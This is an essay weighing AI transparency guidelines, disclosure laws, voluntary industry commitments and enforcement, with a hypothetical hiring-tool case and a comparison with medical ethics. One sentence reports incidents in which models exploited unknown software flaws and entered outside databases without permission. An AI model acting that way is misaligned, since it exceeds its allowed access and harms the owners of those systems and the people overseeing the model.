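# Whether transparency guidelines are enough to make AI safe, and what else would be needed

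## What transparency guidelines ask for, and what a safeguard has to do

AI ethics guidelines are published statements of how people should build or use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups write them. A typical guideline lists a few principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and gives each a paragraph or two. A company that endorses a guideline and then ignores it may lose some reputation, but no authority will penalize it for that breach alone.

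Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found 84 guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Other issuers included universities, charities, a trade-union federation and a political party. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

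It is hard to establish why so many organisations started writing guidelines at about the same time. One guess, from AI Myths' online essay *Ethics guidelines will save us* (which argues against its title), is that enthusiasm and funding coincided with a fear of regulation, when scandals about AI were reaching the public. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for the worst version of this, in which organisations publish ethical commitments to gain reputation or avert regulation without changing their conduct.

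### Three official guidelines

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), since revised twice, calls on those who build or run AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". People should understand in general what AI systems can and cannot do, and know when they are dealing with one, including at work. They should also get a plain account of what led to an output, though only "where feasible and useful". Anyone harmed by an output should have enough information to challenge it. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but member governments are expected to do their best to follow them.

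An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the European Union's version a month earlier. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, including transparency, and asks developers to explain decisions in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. In 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for companies. In a commentary excerpted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, one member of the group called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

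UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021. All 193 member states adopted its text, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct it. Where the threat to human rights is serious, transparency may extend to sharing code or datasets. The recommendation also calls for audits and protection for whistle-blowers. Its text is the most demanding of the three, but UNESCO asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis".

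Voluntary texts can still shape law. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) trace the EU's AI Act back through a 2020 policy paper to the expert group's guidelines. The OECD reports that the EU, the United States and others have adopted its definition of an AI system.

### How often transparency comes up

Transparency was the most common principle in the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, appearing in 73. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Trust appeared in 28, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

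Later counts mostly agree. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, also ranked transparency first in a sample of 100 documents from 29 countries. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five leading principles. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) extended the count to 200 documents. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, reviewed nine earlier reviews and again found transparency and accountability the most common. Privacy comes first in some counts. The counts aren't independent, since they draw on many of the same documents, and how often a principle comes up is weak evidence of how seriously anyone takes it.

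The figure of 73 also calls for caution because it depends on a broad category, which raises the count. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under "transparency" if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, communication or disclosure, among other terms. The documents differed on what developers should reveal, from source code to a system's limitations to the amount of money invested in it. Data-protection offices and non-profits were the main proponents of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

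### Four things people call transparency

Transparency has several meanings, and a company can keep a promise of transparency in one sense while withholding it in every other.

**Explaining an output.** For example, a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant which facts counted against them. This mainly helps the applicant, who can spot a mistake and contest it. Explanations also help engineers. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. An explanation could reveal that it was relying on the snow in the background.

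Explanations can also placate people without informing them. Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from those who benefit from it, and recalls a 1970s experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. Their requests succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93% when they gave an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). An equally empty explanation might be enough for a company that wants customers to stop asking questions.

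Transparency guidelines ask organisations to tell people when AI is in use. For example, a chatbot might identify itself as a chatbot, or a job advertisement might mention that software will sort the applications. This is easy to do and helps the people dealing with the system, but how much it helps depends on what they can do next. An applicant who learns that software will read their CV gains very little if they can't ask for a human reader. They also can't tell from the notice whether the software is any good.

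Transparency guidelines may ask a company to publish facts about itself or its models, such as training data, test results, known weaknesses or internal safety policies. Anyone can read these documents, but they are long and technical, so in practice the readers are researchers, journalists, business customers and officials.

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers how well current transparency practices of all kinds reflect their needs. Among builders, 53% answered "very well", as did 49% of policymakers but only 28% of users. The policymakers' figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited them largely through their own contacts. The survey also measured satisfaction rather than protection. Still, the gap between users and builders is large, and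 it is consistent with Smith and colleagues' explanation that builders have far more say over which documents exist and what form they take.

**Giving an authority or an auditor access.** An inspector gets access to records, models or staff that the public does not. This serves the public indirectly, and it can be compatible with trade secrets and personal privacy when open publication often isn't. It can also reveal things that the other kinds of transparency miss. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) takes up Suzor and colleagues' point that a social-media platform may be able to explain each moderation decision, but finding bias across millions of them requires data on the decisions in bulk.

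Laws often combine several kinds of transparency. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's transparency requirement as covering explanations, traceable data, standard documentation and notices to users. People who build the systems make similar distinctions. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters of systems made of several language models, separates transparency for developers, users and governance.

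None of the four is the same as safety. Weller gives the example of a self-driving car that passes demanding safety tests and almost never crashes. It may make sense to allow it on the road even though nobody fully understands how it works. A perfectly transparent car that kills many people a year would be worse. Transparency is useful when it leads someone to act, and the mechanisms that might prompt action vary widely in strength.

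### From guidelines to rules, audits and licences

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the basic contrast briefly: law can compel, "where policy encourages and ethics guide".

A *disclosure duty* is a legal obligation to publish specified information or report it to an authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is an example. A disclosure duty does not necessarily require a company to change its conduct. If the law only requires a company to publish its error rate, a company with a high error rate complies by publishing it.

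An *enforceable rule* is a requirement that an authority or court can apply, with a penalty or an order for breach. A duty to disclose information, backed by a fine, is one example, but rules can also govern conduct by requiring a test or forbidding a use. New York City's law on hiring tools, for instance, makes a bias audit a condition of using them. Rules can also require what guidelines recommend. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, described in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output properly, and to supply clear instructions. The expert group had asked for much the same in 2019, but without penalties.

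An *audit* examines a system or company against stated criteria, and it is external when people independent of the company carry it out. Mökander and colleagues distinguish auditing from publishing a code of conduct because an audit has to show adherence to a baseline fixed in advance. An auditor therefore needs to know what to examine, which measure to apply and who is responsible for each step. The instruction "be transparent" specifies none of these, so Mökander and colleagues wanted the drafters of the AI Act to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria.

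A *professional standard* binds the members of an occupation through a licence, a code or a recognised technical norm. A doctor who ignores one can lose the right to practise. The obligation applies to the individual and remains when they change employers.

Two further documents matter for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. For example, it might commit the company to hold a model back if tests show that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A *system card*, published with a model, is the developer's own account of the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

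Most guidelines state principles without offering practical ways to carry them out or calling for binding law, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, a summary of the 200-document review. Jobin and colleagues had already found it unclear who was supposed to enforce the principles.

### Five conditions for a safeguard

Under the test used in the rest of this argument, five things have to happen before a company's promise protects anyone. No statute or paper lists all five together.

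1. The commitment is specific enough that the company could break it.
2. The information that comes out is true and complete.
3. Someone outside the company is able to check it.
4. Someone has both the power and the motive to act on the result.
5. They act before the harm is done.

The "someone" in the fourth condition can be a customer who cancels a contract, an insurer or a court, and need not be a government. Many companies will fix a fault without being forced to, but a safeguard matters when a company would rather not, so the test doesn't measure good character.

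A hypothetical vendor sells software for sorting job applications and promises "transparent and fair AI" on its website. Over a year, the software handles applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women. For office jobs, 4,000 men and 4,000 women apply, and half of each group get through. For warehouse supervisor jobs, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software marks down anyone with a gap in employment. Of these applicants, 400 men and 240 women get through.

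The website's promise fails the first condition because nothing the vendor does could clearly violate it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades government policies on a scale whose lower end includes transparency that is "encouraged but not clearly defined", and the vendor's promise belongs there too. CSET recommends fixing vague codes by attaching examples of actions that would count as compliance. So suppose the vendor now promises to publish every January the rates at which men and women get through.

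In January it reports that women got through at 93% of the men's rate. This is correct (2,240 women against 2,400 men), but it leaves out the figure for supervisor jobs, which is 60%. Weller's standard for a faithful explanation is close to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth as well as the truth, and the second condition requires the same.

Even if the vendor agrees to break the figures down by type of job, readers can't verify them on their own. A rejected applicant can't help much, because she sees only her own result. She may receive an honest explanation ("two-year gap in employment") and still learn nothing about the overall pattern. Checking the figures requires the full set of applications and outcomes, and someone competent to analyse them. If the vendor refuses to share that data, the promise fails the third condition.

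Suppose an outside auditor finds the 60% and reports it to the vendor, who paid for the audit and shelves the report. Rejected applicants would have a strong motive to act, but they haven't seen the report and couldn't change the software if they had. The employers could stop using the tool, but it saves them money, and some may prefer not to ask about problems. A public agency might have the power to order a correction but not know that anything is wrong. The fourth condition fails because the people with the power to act are not the people with the motive.

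Finally, suppose the report does reach the agency, and eighteen months later the agency orders the vendor to fix the software. If women applying for the supervisor jobs had got through at the same rate as men, 160 more of them would have reached the next stage. Other people hold those jobs now. Compensation can partly make up for the loss, and the order protects next year's applicants, but the safeguard came too late for those 160 women. The fifth condition would have required a check before the software went into use, or a power to suspend it as soon as bad figures appeared.

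The same five conditions apply to a frontier developer, though the timing is harder. A system card comes out with the model, so outside readers first see the test results at about the time the public gets access. If they find a serious problem, the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

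## The case for relying on transparency first

Some people accept that system cards come late and are hard to check, but still want governments to start with transparency and hold back on other rules. One camp wants the law to require AI companies to disclose what they know about their models' risks, with little other regulation for now. The other wants companies' safety commitments to stay voluntary. Politicians and companies often treat the two positions as one, but the camps disagree about whether a company should be penalized for not disclosing risks.

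### Mandatory disclosure as a way to gather evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three experts to help the state work out how to govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their group published in June 2025, took no side on any particular bill but recommended that the state begin by getting more information from developers.

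Those who would rely on transparency first base their case on the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report by 96 experts. A government that acts on thin evidence may get stuck with rules that turn out to be useless. But "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared", and if AI capabilities jump, it may be too late to do anything.

Regulating AI early risks tying the law to a measure of danger that becomes outdated. For years developers improved their models largely by training bigger ones, so a legislator might reasonably have measured danger by the computing power used in training. By early 2025, much of the improvement came from giving models more computing power while they worked on an answer, and the training needed for a given level of performance had fallen, so a rule based only on training would have become less reliable.

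Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Researchers were already writing about computer security in the 1970s, when the network was small and comparatively easy to change. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It got out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the vulnerabilities remained, and by the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was very hard to change.

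Mandatory disclosure seems to resolve the dilemma because a government can require it now and revise the requirement fairly easily later. Developers know the most about their own models, and much of the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues present on growing risks comes from the companies' own documents. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it added them. Google reported that a model had passed its early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either fact for themselves.

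Companies publish unevenly when disclosure is voluntary, which is the case for making it a legal duty. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects once in use.

Finally, better evidence allows better rules. Suppose a law makes five developers publish how they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and four of them run much the same test. A legislature could then require the fifth to run it too, with a good idea of what it would cost and whether it is practical. Without the disclosures, the legislature would have to invent a test and guess at both.

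### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, since they have the expertise, and makes sure others can check the results. These checks depend on whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues insist on the checking because of what tobacco and oil companies did. Cigarette makers' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI companies have the same motives. They conclude that "transparency alone is insufficient",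 so one of the most influential arguments for starting with transparency also supports further measures.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a second report from some of the same people, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the approach to SB 53, California's disclosure law. It describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. By November 2026, some of that evidence had come from real incidents in which models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get fuller incident reports and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

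Their report isn't an independent second opinion. Scott Singer was a lead writer on both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and contributed to the second, now works at Anthropic. But the idea also has support elsewhere. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around disclosure.

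Everyone quoted so far treats disclosure as a beginning, which leaves open how the next step comes about. Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute describes two of the three Californian disclosure laws it discusses as retreats from stricter regulation. It wants the laws to become "a concrete beginning, rather than a ceiling". But legislators who have just passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. The next step can also be slow. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI policy has only a fraction of that time.

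### Why some want commitments to stay voluntary

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute who favours a voluntary approach, defends "permissionless innovation". As the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view, people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete threat in the near term, and targeted laws should handle specific abuses. On this view, the authorities can prosecute someone who uses AI to commit fraud, but a general duty to file safety documents burdens every developer, including those who have harmed nobody.

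Another reason to rely on transparency first is that a company can rewrite an internal standard in a week, while Congress may need years to amend a statute. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in late September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations in the House AI task force's December 2024 report.

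This is a good argument against detailed technical rules. It is weaker against a duty to disclose, because a law can require a developer to publish its safety framework without specifying what the framework contains. The developer can then update the framework as often as it likes, as long as it publishes the changes.

Companies also complain that state laws differ. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that state-by-state rules are hard to enforce and use up resources that should go to safety research, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao's (高, 2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A company can satisfy all three states fairly easily by meeting the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Complying would be much harder if two states required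 developers to train a model in incompatible ways.

The patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one law rather than none. Under Lehane's own plan, several states would pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt the result as the national standard.

The burden on small firms is generally real, since a start-up with ten people can't set up a compliance department the way a company with thousands of staff can. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues warn against requirements that favour established companies. But the state laws on frontier models cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which very few start-ups train, and they reserve some duties for developers with high revenue. The argument is stronger against laws on everyday systems such as hiring tools, whose vendors may well have only ten employees. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia similarly argue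 that early restrictions on models anyone can download could leave the market to a few companies that keep their models closed.

Competition with China is another concern. If an American company had to wait six months for a licence, a Chinese rival could use those months to catch up, and the most capable models might end up with developers in China, where American law doesn't bind them. This argument is stronger against licensing than against disclosure, because a licence could plausibly take months, while publishing a document that the company has already written takes very little time. Bommasani and colleagues add that seat-belt laws didn't make American carmakers less competitive, and that a serious safety failure could damage the reputation of American AI abroad.

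### The White House's self-regulatory framework

The US administration has chosen a voluntary approach, backed by some pressure. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access to their most advanced closed models before release. The order rules out interpreting the scheme as a licensing system. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what participating companies have agreed to do or whether they have done it.

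The second part of the administration's approach is a public agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. According to Duball, Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do".

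In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The September text had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. These pledges are clearly more specific, since a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken its word. But they remain voluntary, and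 no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if no one outside ever learned what the auditor found.

It is also debatable how voluntary the American system is. Gao reports that in June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw two of its top models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and officials approved their access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls this a system of soft compliance, because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. If the arrangement works because companies know this, as defenders of voluntary commitments could argue, then much of the protection comes from the government's power and not from the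 promise. Five Democratic senators objected that companies and the public need clear rules instead of shifting instructions.

### The draft federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different answer to the patchwork of state laws. Their draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", they wrote in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

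The draft's preemption clause, which would let federal law displace state law, attracted much of the attention. States could not enforce a law that "specifically regulates" model development, but they would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud, and their laws on how people sell and use AI. Some laws are hard to classify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a law on chatbots that talk to the public would probably survive, but might not if it required developers to change how they train the model.

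In return, the draft would impose federal duties close to those in the state laws. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation. Every six months, a licensed outside organisation would have to check their compliance. Because the draft makes disclosure mandatory and adds audits, it doesn't belong with the case for voluntary commitments, although people who want less regulation often support preemption too. The White House's proposal is closer to the voluntary approach. According to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator.

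Whether federal preemption protects people depends on what replaces the state laws. Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal regulation of tobacco overrode more assertive efforts by the states. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the state laws.

Congress has been wary of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was much broader than the 2026 clause. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the 2026 draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the new bill would also let the Commerce Department issue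 emergency orders suspending a model's deployment. The original was only a discussion draft, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the successor as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. At the end of September Congress was at an impasse on AI and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### Guidelines as forerunners of law

One historical argument for guidelines is that they can lead to laws. An example is the EU's rule that people should know when they are talking to a machine.

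In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group wrote that people have a right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, and should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it. The Commission repeated the first point in a policy paper in February 2020 and proposed making it a legal duty in its draft law of April 2021. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

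The guidelines gave lawmakers a sentence to start from and companies about five years' notice of where the law might go. They also let people object before anyone faced a fine. But Article 50 includes only part of the original request. It omits the option of a human, which would have cost companies far more than an on-screen notice.

One success among the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues had counted by 2019 doesn't show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether the EU needed the guidelines to arrive at this rule. Utah also requires chatbots in a range of settings to identify themselves, so the idea may have been obvious enough to become law without the guidelines.

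Frontier models in the United States have followed a similar path. Developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, California and other states then made them compulsory, and the federal draft copied much of the states' approach. This history supports mandatory disclosure more than voluntary guidelines, because if a guideline is valuable for preparing a law, legislators still have to pass that law.

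### What each version depends on

Mandatory disclosure is the right first step if four conditions hold. The documents companies publish must contain true and important facts that outsiders didn't already have, including unflattering ones. Officials must have the staff to read the documents and the means to check them. Legislators must then act on what they learn, probably within a year or two. And any harm in the meantime must be small enough to recover from. This last condition is the hardest to judge in advance, because the approach relies on learning from experience, and some of the risks might not allow a second attempt.

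Relying on voluntary commitments makes sense only if companies keep them even when doing so hurts their business, for example when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Outsiders must also notice broken commitments, and customers, investors or officials must penalize the companies that break them. A legal duty would also have to cost much more than the voluntary version, which seems doubtful for disclosure. If companies already plan to publish their safety practices and hire auditors, a law requiring both would add little to their costs, and it would also cover developers who never signed the commitments.

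## The case that principles fail without enforcement

Some critics of AI guidelines doubt that companies will keep voluntary commitments when doing so is expensive, because publishing principles can benefit them even if nothing else changes. Other critics doubt that transparency would be enough even if companies disclosed everything. People often conflate these complaints, but they call for different remedies.

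### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, AI guidelines had converged on principles much like the four in medical ethics, which are to respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The European Commission's expert group proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", which roughly means that people can find out how a system works. The resemblance makes the AI principles look credible, because the medical ones have greatly influenced doctors and hospitals.

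Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the medical principles had this influence because of four surrounding conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of making the patient better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have nobody in the patient's position. If a company sells courts software that predicts reoffending, its customers are the courts and its main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders, but defendants suffer from any mistakes. One objection is that hospitals also have to balance their budgets. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients to their finances. That seems right, but it means that regulation accounts for some of the protection that Mittelstadt attributes to shared aims.

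Medicine has had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Atrocities by doctors in Nazi Germany led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the United States, the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. The modern code is detailed enough for one doctor to recognise negligence in another. By comparison, the codes of the IEEE and the ACM, the two big professional associations in computing, are short and fairly theoretical. AI developers also come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never meet anyone their system harms.

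Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases. AI developers mostly have to work it out for themselves. Suppose a hiring tool learns from data in which men and women left their jobs early at different rates. One engineer could make sure that a given score means the same risk of leaving for a man as for a woman. Another could make wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances each equally common for both sexes. The tool generally can't do both unless its predictions are perfect. Both engineers are following the principle of fairness, but everyone's agreement on that principle doesn't justify either choice.

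This gap has narrowed somewhat since 2019. Tidjon and Khomh collected 121 attempts to put AI principles into practice, including 28 software tools, 20 laws or regulations and 10 training courses. But 26 of the attempts were themselves guidelines, and Tidjon and Khomh still found too few effective tools and practical courses.

Finally, a negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and their licence, whereas a programmer expelled from the ACM can keep programming. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. An experiment also found that the ACM's own code had little effect on software developers' decisions.

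### How far the comparison holds

Mittelstadt admits that the principles of medical ethics have not been "an unqualified success". Clouser and Gert, two philosophers of medicine, complained in 1990 that the principles served at best as a checklist of issues to remember. If principles struggled with courts, licences and centuries of practice behind them, they will presumably do worse without any of these, which supports Mittelstadt's argument. But medicine itself doesn't meet the standard in his title, since nothing guarantees ethical doctors. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that principles without enforcement won't change much when following them requires a sacrifice, and that claim is enough for the present question.

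A comparison with one profession also can't show which of the four differences matters most. Food manufacturers owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders, not consumers, and the people who design their products don't need a professional licence. Food in rich countries is still fairly safe, largely because inspectors can close a factory and customers can sue. This suggests that legal accountability matters most of the four. It is also the difference that governments can change fastest, since legislation can't give AI developers a professional culture built up over two hundred years.

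Governments have started to change it. When Mittelstadt wrote, neither Europe nor the United States had a general law on AI. The EU now has the AI Act and California has SB 53, but neither law obliges developers to put their users' interests ahead of their shareholders'. Mittelstadt allowed that the principles could be called a success if regulation establishing such duties emerged from AI ethics, and the EU's move from guidelines to the AI Act is a partial example. American research ethics is a less encouraging precedent for putting principles before law, because Congress passed the National Research Act four years before the Belmont Report set out its principles.

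### Why disclosure may not lead to control

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) gives reasons to think that transparency could fail even if a law forced every AI company to disclose what it knows. People who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing inside a system gives them the knowledge to govern it. Ananny and Crawford describe ten limits to this idea, and five seem most important for AI.

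Disclosure does little if the people who read it have no power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of the data-broker industry, which trades in personal information and has so far withstood calls for openness. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. If every large vendor of hiring software published equally bad figures for women, a woman who read them all would still have to apply through one of those vendors.

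Even when people could act on the information, finding and understanding it may take more time than they have. Someone who applies for 40 jobs might receive 40 notices about different tools. To use them, she would have to look up each tool's test results, compare figures that the vendors calculated in different ways, and decide which employers to avoid, which very few job seekers will do.

A company can also hide a fact by publishing too much. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, so that anyone looking for the incriminating page has to search hundreds of reams of paper. An AI developer could similarly report one failed safety test on page 300 of a system card, among 200 that the model passed.

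Some systems are hard to understand even with full access. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google's engineers could inspect the whole system but couldn't say precisely where the problem was. Publishing the code would have given outsiders the same information the engineers already had.

Documents also go out of date. A system card describes a model as it was when the developer tested it. If the developer later retrains the model or gives it access to email and a web browser, the old results may be a poor guide to what it will do.

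Ananny and Crawford make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often these problems occur. Some of the problems also have solutions that rely on transparency. A regulator could require a two-page summary with the failed tests at the top, and new test results whenever the model changes substantially. A paid inspector could read the documents so that job applicants don't have to. But an inspector without the power to order changes couldn't act on what they read, so the lack of power seems to be the most serious of the five limits.

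Ananny and Crawford want to keep transparency, but they treat each of its limits as a clue to what else a system of accountability needs. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* takes up this idea by proposing to describe public-sector systems in ways that are useful to particular groups of people. Ananny and Crawford also suggest asking whether anyone should build a system if even people with a complete view of it can't explain its successes and failures.

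### Ethics washing as an incentive

The argument about ethics washing is partly about money. Mittelstadt writes that signing up to a code without clear and enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing", while it can benefit their reputation immediately. The code may also help a company avoid or delay legislation.

Suppose a proposed law would cost a company $50 million a year and has a 40% chance of passing this year. Publishing a set of principles costs $1 million. If the principles reduce the law's chances to 35%, they save the company $2.5 million on average, before counting any gain in reputation. This calculation is the same whether or not anyone at the company follows the principles. A company that sincerely intends to follow them would publish them too, so outsiders learn very little from their publication.

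There is some evidence that voluntary programmes reduce demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict environmental regulation when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest programmes of their own. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is worrying for AI, where the largest American developers have signed a joint commitment, although people may react differently to AI than to pollution. But when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it sometimes rises, depending on people's politics.

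*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, when the regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt it. This saves the public some administrative costs but also causes delays. Whether the savings justify the delays depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime and how well the companies regulate themselves.

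The American chemical industry is a useful case because its code, Responsible Care, had no real penalties and researchers could measure pollution. The industry's trade association launched the code in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The code contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution, and companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the code.

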